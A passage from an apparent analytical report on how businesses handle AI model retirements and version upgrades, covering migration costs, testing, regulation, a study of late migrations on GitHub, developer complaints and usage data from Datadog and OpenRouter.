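Eleven models passed the first step. Two of OpenAI's open-weight models then failed the second because they didn't consistently use the format that Verint's software reads. Verint ruled out three more because it couldn't be confident they were more accurate than the old model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was too slow. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the most accurate answers, but it cost more and was available in only one of the four regions outside the United States that Verint compared. The company chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, for most of the work and Amazon's Nova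 2 Lite for requests that include files.

Verint considered its old model good enough and kept using it until the model's retirement forced a switch. Qwen3-32B was more accurate, faster and cheaper, so the company had stayed on a worse model than it could have had.

The firm may then need to repair its prompts. At Tursio, some prompts grew from a few lines to a page, after which GPT-4.1 passed all the original tests. Verint tried rewriting its prompt by hand and with two automatic tools, but none of the new versions was clearly better than the old one. The results possibly differed because Tursio needs exact database operations, while Verint's model mostly writes ordinary sentences from documents it is given. A firm can't easily tell in advance whether rewriting will help, so OpenAI recommends running the old prompt first and changing it only to fix failures found in testing.

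Even a good test set won't contain everything customers send, so many companies switch gradually. GitLab, a software-development company, first turns a new model on for a small percentage of users and increases the share if all goes well, according to its *Model Migration Process*. If something goes wrong, it switches everyone back to the old model.

A business can return to the old model only while it is still in service, so GitLab aims to finish migrating at least two to four weeks before the provider's shutdown date. With the 60 days' notice that Anthropic now usually gives, this leaves about four and a half to six and a half weeks to migrate. GitLab allows one to two weeks for a simple update from the same provider and one to two months for a complex one, such as a major new version that breaks existing code. A complex migration could use up the whole notice period.

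Tursio's first migration took a couple of months. The company says it can now do one in a couple of weeks, using its new test set and a fixed procedure. It may have needed the speed, because OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4.5-preview, the model Tursio had moved to, before shutting down GPT-4-32k. Other firms could probably save time in the same way, though building the tests would still take months.

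### Checks in banking and medicine

Some firms have to do more than check that a new model works. Verint, which sells to large companies, rejected many models in internal vetting because of concerns about bias, licences or where the provider would process data, or because they cost too much to host in some regions. In banking and medicine, regulators may also expect formal re-validation.

Validation in a bank means that people who didn't build a model check that it does what the bank needs. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that called for banks to validate a model before using it, monitor it afterwards, and validate any material change. The guidance also covered models bought from outside suppliers, but it defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. That definition fits a system that scores loan applicants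 much better than one that drafts letters, so two departments of the same bank could face very different costs for the same version change.

In the United States, a manufacturer that sells a medical device under the usual clearance process needs a new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, the law has also let manufacturers submit a plan that describes future changes and how they will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without a new submission each time. This suits a manufacturer that retrains its own model on new scans. Such a plan is harder to write for an outside provider's next language model, because the manufacturer doesn't know what that model will be like.

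These rules apply only to the product, so a hospital doesn't need clearance to change the language model that writes its appointment reminders. Where the rules apply, the checks add about the same cost however good the new model is, and they may take longer than the provider's notice period.

### How much of the work coding agents can do

By late 2026, AI coding agents can do much of the programming in a migration. OpenAI offers a single command that has its agent, Codex, move a project to the GPT-6 family. Anthropic says a similar command for Claude Code changes the model name, replaces settings that no longer work, and then lists what a person should check.

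The clearest reports of time saved come from ordinary code migrations, such as moving a program to a new version of a programming language. In its announcement of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the payments company Stripe used the model to complete a migration across 50 million lines of code in a day, and that a team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. This is one customer's result from early testing. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with AI agents, summarises an older, year-long study at Google that found a smaller saving. Three developers completed 39 migrations with a language model that wrote about three-quarters of the changes, and participants estimated that the work took about half as long as before.

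A change of AI model is harder to check than an ordinary code migration. If an agent replaces an old library, tests usually show whether the program still works. After a change of model, the answers can be worse even if the code is flawless. Agents also lack some of the information they need. *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) notes, for example, that source code doesn't show which scripts a company actually runs. At Bloomberg, the teams that own the software still review and deploy every change.

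Agents could handle more of a migration than the code changes. Tripathi and colleagues planned in 2025 to have a language model rewrite failed prompts, and current agents can run a test set, read the failures and try again until it passes. But if the tests are poor, a prompt may pass them and still give bad answers. People still have to decide what a good answer is, grade enough examples to check the automatic grader, and take responsibility for the switch. A firm that already has good tests may now be able to migrate in a few days, but a firm with none will save less time because building them takes much of the time.

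### When an upgrade pays

A firm that is free to stay on its old version can compare the benefit of moving with the cost. It should upgrade when

*monthly gain × months of use > migration cost + expected loss from regressions*

The monthly gain includes both better work and lower prices. The months of use end when the firm switches to another version or the provider retires the new one, and a training-only pause could extend them. The expected loss is the chance of regressions that the tests miss, multiplied by the damage they would cause.

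Suppose, using invented numbers, that a better model would save the claims firm $3,000 a month, mainly because fewer claims would need a person. The firm expects to use the model for 12 months, so it would save $36,000 in total. Migration would cost $40,000, roughly two people's work for two months at $10,000 a month each. The firm keeps its old model because switching would cost more than it saves, even before counting any regressions.

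Regressions could weaken the case for upgrading. If the new model mishandled just two of the 2,000 daily claims that the old one got right, and each mistake cost $50 to correct, the firm would lose about $3,000 a month, which would cancel its entire gain. If it took two months to notice and fix the problem, the loss would be $6,000. With a one-in-three chance of this, the expected loss would be $2,000.

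A cheaper migration could change the decision. If a coding agent and an existing test set cut the cost from $40,000 to $15,000, the firm would be $19,000 better off upgrading, even after subtracting that expected loss. A bank with the same gain that needs a $50,000 validation would still keep its current version.

Once its version is scheduled for retirement, the firm can no longer avoid the cost of moving. If the version will shut down in a year, the firm can move now and use the better model for that year, or wait and move once to whatever is best by then. Moving now brings in $36,000, but the version it moves to will probably retire sooner than one released next year, so the firm may have to pay for another migration earlier. Waiting until the deadline can be sensible, then, even for a firm that would like the better model today.

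Small improvements also add up while a firm waits. Suppose the claims firm turns down the upgrade, and a year later another model comes out that would save a further $3,000 a month. Moving straight to the newest model would then save $6,000 a month, or $72,000 over 12 months, and the migration would still cost about $40,000. The firm would upgrade, even though neither improvement alone would have been enough to cover the migration in that time.

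## What happens when a pinned model is retired

A business that puts off migrating from a pinned model has to finish by the shutdown date, or its requests start to fail. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, followed thousands of public software projects through retirements at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and estimated that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown, though a late migration doesn't always mean that something broke.

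### How Kim counted late migrations

GitHub is a website where programmers store code. Its public projects, called repositories, keep a dated record of every change. Each change, called a commit, has a short message from the programmer. Kim, a researcher at Myongji University in Seoul, searched commit messages from 2024 to September 2026 for the names of retired models alongside words such as "deprecated" and "migrate", and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 repositories.

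Kim then matched the commits to the providers' official retirement dates and dropped those that moved towards a retired model. That left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models or interfaces that had already shut down. Of those, 72% came after the shutdown date.

A keyword search picks up many irrelevant changes, such as edits to a list of model names. Two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300 matched commits and agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so Kim gave the early commits less weight. For example, 100 matched commits might include 28 from before the shutdown and 72 from after it. If 45% of the early ones and 80% of the late ones were genuine (invented rates), about 13 early and 58 late migrations would remain, raising the late share from 72% to 82%. Kim's calculation used the rates found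 for each provider and also gave 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

Kim's 82% estimate excludes commits made more than 30 days before a retirement was announced, so projects that had chosen to upgrade before then don't count as early migrations. It also leaves out abandoned projects that never migrated. The figure therefore describes developers who were still using a model when its provider announced its retirement and who eventually switched to another.

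### Late migrations and broken software

The two researchers who read the sample classed 40% of the genuine migrations after a shutdown as repairs to software in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of breakage, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. These findings are milder than Kim's abstract, which describes the late migrations as coming after "the application had started failing".

Some of the planned changes may have followed a failure that the programmer didn't mention. Others probably came from software that nobody was using at the time, or from projects that had stopped calling the model months before they removed its name. Providers also sometimes keep a model running past its official retirement date. If 40% of late migrations were repairs and 82% of all migrations were late, then about a third of all migrations repaired live software after a shutdown. This figure is rough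 because the sample took equal numbers of commits from each provider. The readers also found breakage in some migrations made before the shutdown, so retirement can't have caused every failure.

Only 9% of late migrations came within a week of the shutdown and 27% within a month, while 45% took more than three months. Kim concludes that a retirement typically leaves an application broken for weeks. But the slowest fixes were probably for software that few people relied on, and a business with customers waiting would presumably act sooner.

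Most failures were obvious because the provider returned an error and the feature stopped. But in 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the software hid the error. One program that identified dog breeds from photographs answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Others returned an empty result or switched to demonstration data. The claims firm would have this problem if its software treated a failed request as a claim with no damage listed.

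A dated snapshot directly caused the trouble in only 6 of the 118 genuine migrations on which both readers agreed. That count is a minimum, because the readers agreed less often about this label than about the others. More projects may have pinned a model, since in 94% of migrations the programmer had to edit the program's source code, which Kim takes as a sign that the model's name was written into it. Removing the date from that name would seldom have helped, because the undated alias usually shuts down along with its last snapshot.

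### Sixty days' notice and a year's notice

Developers were much more likely to move in time when OpenAI gave them a year to leave its Assistants API than when Anthropic gave them about 60 days to leave a model. The table lists some of the retirements in Kim's study, with figures not corrected for false matches.

| Model or interface | Days of notice | Commits | Share after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
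| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

In Kim's regression on the OpenAI and Anthropic retirements, the odds of migrating late were a little over 60% lower for each doubling of the notice period.

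Much of that effect seems to come from the Assistants API. About 85% of commits were late across all the retirements with 60 to 62 days' notice, and 81% were late across those with about six months' notice. The large improvement appears only with a full year's notice. The Assistants API was also unusual because it was an interface, so leaving it meant rewriting code instead of changing a model's name. Kim notes that this may have made developers plan ahead. The study is good evidence that 60 days is too short for many projects, but weaker evidence that a year's notice would have the same effect for an ordinary model.

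Short notice produced a rush of repairs. In the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1, developers made fixes at 25 times the earlier weekly rate. After OpenAI closed its Assistants API, the rate only about doubled. The readers found breakage in 63% of the late migrations from Anthropic's models, compared with 19% for OpenAI's.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a less definite deadline. Google published an earliest possible shutdown date when it released the model, and in March 2026 it postponed the shutdown from March 31 to June 1. From February through July, developers made 23 to 29 commits a week to move projects off the model, with no rush around either date. Kim couldn't tell whether Google had withdrawn the model gradually or these projects depended on it less.

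A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Several programmers in the study learned of a retirement from the error message. Providers email the account that created the access key, and that account may belong to a contractor who left long ago. Other businesses get the email but use the model only through another company's product. A customer of the business-software company Zoho posted OpenAI's email about the Assistants API on Zoho's help forum, in a thread also titled *Deprecation notice*, and asked what it meant for people using Zoho's integration.

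### How much code developers changed

The size of a migration depended heavily on the type of application. Kim classified each one by the code the programmer changed and took the median for each type.

| Type of application | Migrations | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Document retrieval | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned | 62 | 14 | 693 |

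A prompt-only application sends instructions and material to a model and uses the reply, as the claims firm's software does. Agents also let the model operate other software, and retrieval systems search a collection of documents for material to include in the prompt. Fine-tuned applications need the most new code because the customer can't transfer the extra training from the retired model to its replacement.

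The 693-line figure for fine-tuning comes from only 62 commits. When Kim counted only the migrations that the readers had confirmed, the median was between 224 and 411 added lines for each of the three more complex types of software, and 7 for prompt-only software. The large gap between simple and complex applications is therefore more reliable than the exact figure for fine-tuning.

Lines of code are a poor measure of how much work a migration takes a business. Six lines can take five minutes to write and a month to test, while an AI coding assistant can write several hundred lines quickly. Assistants were listed as co-authors on 43% of the matched commits. Few of these projects seem to have done much testing. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned a set of tests for the model's answers, and 11% of the changes added a line that checked something. Some developers may have tested elsewhere,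 but many probably changed the model name, saw that the program ran and did no further testing, so they would have missed regressions that appear only in the answers.

Some projects send their requests through a layer of software that lets them change models or providers in one place. Only 3% of the migrations were in projects that already had such a layer, and 70% of those migrations still came after the shutdown.

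Developers rarely switched to a competitor when a model was retired. Among the 2,236 commits that named a new model, only 8% changed provider, and another 16% added a second provider but kept the first. Most of the rest moved to a newer model from the same provider. Developers whose software had broken were no more likely to switch providers than the others.

Experience with an earlier retirement made no detectable difference to whether repositories migrated in time. Kim found 85 repositories that had gone through at least two retirements, and 73% of their migrations were late for the first retirement, the same share as for later ones. The sample is too small to rule out a modest improvement. Fixes for later retirements came sooner, at a median of 22 days after the shutdown, compared with 45 days for the first.

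### From public projects to businesses

Public repositories contain some commercial software, but also student exercises, demonstrations and personal tools, and Kim's figures don't separate these. A bank's code for processing loan applications would normally be private, so it wouldn't be in the study.

Hobby projects alone probably don't explain the late migrations. Projects that more than 100 GitHub users had starred were late about as often as those with no stars, even after Kim excluded projects that mainly maintain lists of models. But stars indicate interest from other programmers, and a popular free tool may have nobody responsible for keeping it running.

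Companies with large customers seem to plan further ahead. Verint, a customer-service company, compared replacements for Claude 3 Haiku as its retirement approached, while 86% of the public commits replacing that model came after it was retired. GitLab aims to finish its migrations weeks before a shutdown. Kim's 82% is therefore probably too high for companies like these, and the median of six added lines is a poor measure of the work they do. A small firm whose only programmer has left may be much more like the projects in the study.

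### After the October 2026 shutdown

Kim's data end before the largest retirement so far. OpenAI was due to shut down a group of models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and o1, on October 23, 2026. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counts seventeen by including the fine-tuned versions that customers would lose. On October 27, Batista (2026) reported in the Brazilian technology press, in *Fim de uma era*, that the models were off. By mid-November, OpenAI had removed them from its list of upcoming shutdowns.

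Nobody appears to have published a count of the applications that failed. Batista mainly advises developers on how to find and replace the old model names, and reports no outages. This lack of reports is weak evidence that little went wrong, since a broken feature at a small company rarely makes the news and some failures are silent. Customers had six months' notice, but in earlier retirements with that much notice, most of the remaining projects still moved late. If customers behaved the same way this time, some were still making repairs in December.

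### Complaints from paying developers

Developers who pay for OpenAI's API often object to model retirements on the company's forum. They explain why a newer model is sometimes not an adequate replacement, though their posts can't establish how common a problem is. Some of the most specific complaints are about text-to-speech models, which read text aloud.

In *Gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-12-15 still truncates final sentences*, a developer explained that their product still used the March 2025 snapshot of a speech model because the December snapshot often cut off the last sentence. OpenAI's servers returned a success response each time, so the product couldn't easily detect the missing words. Sending the same text again sometimes produced a complete recording. Other developers in the thread found that the December version didn't follow directions about how to speak, including one who had asked for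 a theatrical Shakespearean delivery and got a monotone.

OpenAI had scheduled the March snapshot to shut down on July 23, 2026. Developers in *Deprecation notice* then noticed that it had disappeared from the list, and soon afterwards that it had returned. One of them decided to use another company's speech model. OpenAI now plans to shut down both snapshots, along with its older speech models, on January 6, 2027.

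The recommended replacement for all of them, gpt-realtime-2.1-mini, doesn't work with the interface that the old models use. Digital Matters' *The OpenAI TTS Shutdown Is January 6* (2026) explains that a program currently sends text in one request and gets back an audio file, but with the new model it has to open a live connection, send the text and collect the audio in pieces. Developers will therefore have to rewrite their software even if they like the new voice.

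The journalist Jason Snell had used one of OpenAI's older voices for his audio newsletter for only six months when he learned of its retirement. He explains in Six Colors' *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (2026) that he chose the voice, one of OpenAI's least advanced, because it was among the few that reliably read every word and added none. After testing alternatives for about a week, he switched to a new model from ElevenLabs, a speech company. It costs him dollars a month instead of pennies, and he had to build a check that turns each recording back into text and compares it with the original. Still, he calls the new voice "remarkably good".

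The problem is harder for Listen Later, an app that turns saved articles into a podcast, because its founder built the whole business on OpenAI's voices and some customers have listened to the same one for years. Many of these customers are visually impaired. Snell, whose site the app once sponsored, points out that they have grown attached to the sound and rhythm of a particular voice. A more natural voice may not be an acceptable substitute for them.

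Some developers care more about speed and predictability. In *Is GPT 4.1 Mini API getting retired?*, one asked OpenAI to keep a model that is "fast", "literal" and "boring" for games and automated workflows, where a model that reasons before answering takes too long. The developer would also have accepted better controls for turning the reasoning off. OpenAI could meet this request for a particular kind of cheap model without making its best models any stronger.

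The losses from fine-tuning are easier to understand. In *Deprecation notice*, one customer asked OpenAI not to retire the fine-tuned models that many developers had spent a disproportionate amount of time adjusting. Another said they would sooner move to Mistral, a French AI company, or to Chinese or open-source models than fine-tune again with OpenAI. Judging by Kim's 8% figure, most developers who make such threats probably stay, but those who must redo their fine-tuning anyway have less to lose by leaving.

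Forum posts can also be wrong. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a developer reported that the proposed replacements refused more requests and wrote with less variety. Another user replied that the post made several false statements and couldn't have been written in good faith. The speech complaints are more convincing because several people described similar faults, and one shared recordings from both versions.

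### The protest over GPT-4o in ChatGPT

The best-known protest against a retirement came mostly from consumers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after paying users objected, and removed it again on February 13, 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026). Many of them valued its warmth and conversational style, and *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". GPT-4o stayed available through the API, so the protest is evidence about people's attachment to a chatbot but not much evidence about business software.

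### What complaints can show

The developers' complaints are credible evidence that withdrawing a model can do harm. Ted Sanders of OpenAI accepted part of their point in a comment that Willison reposted in 2025. He wrote that it was impossible to prevent regressions in every use, especially where developers had tuned their prompts to an older model's quirks.

A pause only on training wouldn't cause this harm, because OpenAI could still keep the March speech snapshot available to a developer who asks for it. The developer's complaint is evidence that they depend on an existing model, but not of how much they would lose if better models stopped arriving.

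Some people who complain clearly do want better models. In *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, a user who wanted an old version back wrote, "I am not asking OpenAI to stop upgrading." The developer who reported missing sentences would have been satisfied if OpenAI had fixed the newer speech model. A pause on models stronger than today's best would presumably allow that fix, but the developer was still asking for an improvement.

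The complaints also come from people whom a retirement hurt. A developer who changed six lines and got better answers has little reason to post about it. A forum full of complaints would not include a migration like Verint's, which left the company with a better model. Counting posts would therefore exaggerate the average harm from retirements and miss what other customers gained from having to switch models.

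## Which model versions businesses actually run

GPT-4o looks almost abandoned in one set of usage figures but popular in another. Zhang, Zhang and Xu found in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) that its share of spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models, peaked at 18% and had fallen below 1% by May 2025, a year after its launch. In March 2026, 22% of the organisations in Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* still used it.

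Both figures can be right. Datadog counts organisations, so one that sends GPT-4o a few requests a day counts as much as one that sends millions. The OpenRouter figure compares spending on GPT-4o with spending on every other model. The customers also differ, since OpenRouter mainly attracts developers who want to switch models easily.

### Old models in company software

Datadog sells software that companies use to monitor their programs, including the requests those programs send to AI models. Its figures come from the records of more than a thousand customers rather than managers' recollections of which models they use. GPT-4o was still the most common model in the March 2026 records. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in use at 19% of organisations, and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, reached 17% in its first month. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, also new, was at a similar level.

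One organisation can appear in several of these percentages. About 70% used three or more models, and the share using more than six had nearly doubled. Datadog concludes that teams are quick to try new releases and slow to remove old ones. The Sonnet figures fit this, because a company that had replaced Sonnet 4.5 would no longer be counted among its users.

Datadog sells tools for managing a growing collection of models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem. It also hand-picked the seven models whose use it compared, and its customers rely on cloud services more than most companies do. Still, companies that pay to monitor their AI requests probably know which models they run. If even they leave old models in place, companies that keep less careful track may well do the same.

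The 22% of organisations using GPT-4o includes some that never pinned a version, because the alias `gpt-4o` still pointed to an old snapshot. The figure is therefore better evidence that old models stay in use than that companies deliberately pin them.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that more than half of AI customers on Microsoft's Azure cloud used only one model in a given month. This seems to contradict Datadog on how many models a company uses, but the Azure data end in June 2025, nine months before Datadog's, and the share of customers using several models had been rising for two years. The Azure data also cover only what a company buys through Azure, which at the time sold OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's. A company with GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud would have counted as using one model.

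Unlike Datadog's percentages, the Azure records show how companies divide their usage among models. Most customers with more than one model sent over 90% of their usage to a single model. Demirer and colleagues take this to mean that companies were mostly experimenting with the others. (One of the four works at Amazon and two at Microsoft, and both companies sell access to models.) If Datadog's customers behave similarly, many of the 17% that used Sonnet 4.6 in its first month may only have been trying it out. An old model may also account for little of a company's usage, perhaps in one minor tool that nobody has updated.

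Li and colleagues also found old and new versions side by side in the Chinese data on open-weight models they collected in late 2025. They suggest that a version that has passed a company's tests can remain its standard choice after stronger ones come out. They warn that their figures cover only one period and can't show how fast customers replace a model.

### What companies say about upgrading

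Large companies run a mixture of new and old models, according to a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) asked senior managers at 100 of the world's largest companies which models they used in production, not just in testing. Of the Anthropic customers surveyed, 75% were running Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its newest models. Of the OpenAI customers, 46% were running GPT-5.2 or its Pro version. Many OpenAI customers also kept earlier models, often because they had adopted them early and the models still "work well enough".

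Anthropic's customers look much more up to date than OpenAI's partly because they had more time to upgrade. Sonnet 4.5 had been on sale since September 2025, while GPT-5.2 came out in December, less than two months before the survey appeared. OpenAI also supplied 78 of the 100 companies in the sample, compared with Anthropic's 44, so about 36 companies were running GPT-5.2 and about 33 were running one of the new Claude models. For large companies, putting GPT-5.2 into production at that rate within two months is fast.

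Businesses also use the two providers' models for different work. OpenAI led in general chatbots, company document search and customer support, which were among the first uses large companies adopted. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. This may explain some of the difference in upgrading, because programmers have more to gain from a better model than companies whose support chatbots already answer most questions.

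Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI. It also didn't choose the companies at random, and Wang and colleagues say the sample may contain too many companies that are ahead in adopting AI. That would tend to exaggerate the use of new models.

Some companies don't choose a model version. In the same survey, 65% said they preferred AI products from their existing software suppliers when available. A company that buys a finished product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot usually leaves the choice of model to the supplier, which may upgrade it without any work by the customer.

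Upgrading looks more common in an older survey. Menlo Ventures (2025), another venture capital firm, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at startups and large companies between June 30 and July 10, 2025. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% had not changed models, and 11% had changed provider. That 11% is close to the 8% that Kim found among public software projects whose models were retired, so two quite different methods show that customers seldom leave a provider.

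The 66% is harder to interpret, because a company can upgrade some of its work and leave the rest. The claims firm could truthfully say it had upgraded even if only its programmers had changed models, but Datadog would still count it as a user of an old model. The 23% is clearer, because these companies had gone a year without changing models while all the main providers were releasing better ones.

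Menlo Ventures also reports that within a month of Claude 4's release in May 2025, 45% of Anthropic's customers were using Claude 4 Sonnet, while the share using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had dropped from 83% to 16%. The drop may have taken longer than a month, however, because Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, and on OpenRouter Claude 3.5 lost three-quarters of its share of spending within four weeks of that release. If Menlo's companies behaved like OpenRouter's customers, many had left Claude 3.5 before Claude 4 was released. Otherwise, most of them had ignored Claude 3.7 for three months, which would make them less eager to upgrade than the figures suggest.

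Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Its conclusion that customers move "en masse" to the best model and pay for performance suits Anthropic, which sells expensive new models. The percentages also come from fewer than 150 people, because only some of the 150 worked for Anthropic customers.

Sonnet 4.6's 17% in its first month isn't directly comparable with Claude 4 Sonnet's 45%, because the 45% is a share of Anthropic's customers, while Datadog's 17% is a share of every organisation in its data, including those that don't use Anthropic. If, hypothetically, half the organisations in Datadog's data used Anthropic, 17% of all organisations would be 34% of the Anthropic customers among them.

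### Turnover on OpenRouter

OpenRouter publishes data on how much its customers use each model. This is the best public source on how quickly new versions replace old ones, and the only one here with detailed figures from the second half of 2026. Zhang and colleagues, three university researchers, rebuilt OpenRouter's weekly records from February 2024 to October 2026.

Researchers followed 62 leading versions, each in the top tenth for ability at release. They measured each version's share of spending starting four weeks after launch, to give developers time to begin using it. From that point, the typical version lost half of its share within 12 weeks and three-quarters within 20. After a year, it had about 4% of its starting share left.

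Lists of the most popular models change just as fast. Demirer and colleagues report that the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of its usage, and that none of them had existed ten months earlier.

How quickly a leading version loses share depends a lot on the kind of work. OpenRouter sorts a sample of its requests by subject, so Zhang and colleagues could measure how long a leading version took to lose half of its share in each subject.

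| Use | Share of classified usage | Weeks to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 |
| Translation | 0.9% | No measurable loss |

Programming makes up half of the usage, so it largely determines the average of about 12 weeks. A firm that uses AI to read contracts or invoices has little reason to expect the models it uses to fall out of use that quickly. The result for translation may partly reflect slow adoption, because translation customers were still adopting new versions for most of the first year, which would hide some of the later decline.

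OpenRouter's customers also differ from businesses in general. Many are startups and makers of coding tools, and big companies with negotiated contracts buy elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues describe the customers they observe as the most sensitive to a model's price and ability, and expect companies that have tested and approved a model to migrate more slowly. Their 12-week figure is therefore probably near the fast end for business software.

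A new model isn't always one of the most capable. Demirer and colleagues combined models' results on standard tests into a single score and found that in December 2025 about 90% of usage went to models scoring 0.6 or less, while the best available model scored above 0.7. Many customers choose a recent model that is small, fast and cheap. They keep up with new releases but don't need the strongest one, at least for that work.

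### The users who stay

Most people who try a model on OpenRouter soon stop using it, but a few groups stay much longer. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) grouped users by the month they first tried a model and tracked how many came back in later months. About 40% of the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, when those models were new, were still active in the fifth month. Groups that started later left much sooner. The pattern was most extreme for GPT-4o mini, where only the users who started at its launch in July 2024 stayed in large numbers.

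*The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025), a separate essay on the same data, gives slightly different figures of almost 35% for Gemini in the fifth month and roughly 40% for Claude in the fourth. The general finding holds with either set of figures.

The essay's title refers to its explanation, which is that some developers have a valuable task no model can yet do, and they test each new model on it. When one succeeds, they build their software around it and have little reason to switch. Users who arrive later are mostly experimenting, because the people with the hardest problems have already found a model that works for them.

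A simpler explanation also fits the data. People who start using a model in the month it comes out are often experienced developers with working products, and they might stay active on any major model longer than casual visitors would. The retention figures can't distinguish between the two explanations because they record only whether users returned, not what they were doing.

The retention figures also include anyone who returns, even after a gap. A developer who moved nearly everything to a newer Claude but left one small job on Claude 4 Sonnet would count as retained. So 40% of users could still be active while sending the model only a small part of their work. A user who moved completely from Claude 4 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 counts as lost, even though Anthropic kept the customer.

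Two groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again after two or three months as some users returned. Aubakirova and colleagues think these developers tried other models and decided that DeepSeek suited their work better. If so, a few customers compared an older version with its competitors and chose the older one.

The team came from OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz. OpenRouter takes a fee on what its customers spend, so it benefits when developers believe they need access to many models.

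### Replacing a model or adding another

When developers adopt a new model, they may drop an old one or start using AI more. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter around three model launches in early 2025 to see which happened.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly replaced its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose use fell as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, soon became more popular than comparable cheap models, but none of them lost users when it arrived. Fradkin concluded that it had expanded the market. In all three cases, the initial jump in use levelled off within a few weeks.

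The third launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also seemed to expand the market at first, but developers could then use only a restricted, free version. When Demirer and colleagues, including Fradkin, returned to the question with more data, they found that use of DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped growing as the full version spread. Some of the work that went to Gemini might otherwise have gone to those two models.

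Comparisons like these can mislead if something else happens in the same week. If a large application had joined OpenRouter just as Gemini 2.0 Flash came out, for example, its usage would have looked like growth caused by the new model. The evidence for replacement is stronger for Claude, because the fall in use of one version closely matched the rise in use of the other. But Demirer and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 kept a substantial number of users after much of its usage had moved to Claude 4 Sonnet.

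Fradkin also found that individual applications used several models at once. Two popular coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, relied mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but also sent substantial work to Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These tools let programmers choose their own model, so part of the variety reflects their different preferences.

More recent data show the same mixture inside applications. Zhang and colleagues tracked 277 applications on OpenRouter between April 2025 and November 2026. A new leading version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching the platform, and its share peaked about four weeks later. Older versions lost share inside each application almost as fast as they did across OpenRouter. But the application pages name only the ten most-used models, so an application could keep using an old model for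 a small job for years without anyone outside the company seeing it.

Customers can spend about as much on an old version as before even when its share falls. OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Among the 28 leading versions still on sale a year after launch, the typical one had lost 91% of its share but only 8% of its revenue, because total spending had grown about twelvefold.

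This result probably overstates how well old versions keep their revenue outside OpenRouter. It excludes versions that had already disappeared, and spending on OpenRouter grew faster than the total revenue of the largest AI developers. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78% in its first year if spending on OpenRouter had grown only as fast as those developers' revenue. Steady revenue also doesn't prove that the same customers stayed, because new ones may have replaced those who left.

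Zhang and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of a leading version's lost share to newer models from other companies, yet only 11% of the companies in Menlo's survey had changed provider. Growth helps explain how both can be true, because a rival can gain share when customers add its model and keep their existing one. If a firm keeps spending $1,000 a month on Claude and starts spending $4,000 on a new Gemini model for extra work, Claude's share of its spending drops from 100% to 20%, even though the firm still pays Anthropic the same amount.

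Large companies' budgets for language models are growing, so they could add new models without switching off old ones. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, average annual spending on language models rose from about $4.5 million to $7 million in two years, and the companies expected it to reach $11.6 million the following year.

### One old model measured four ways

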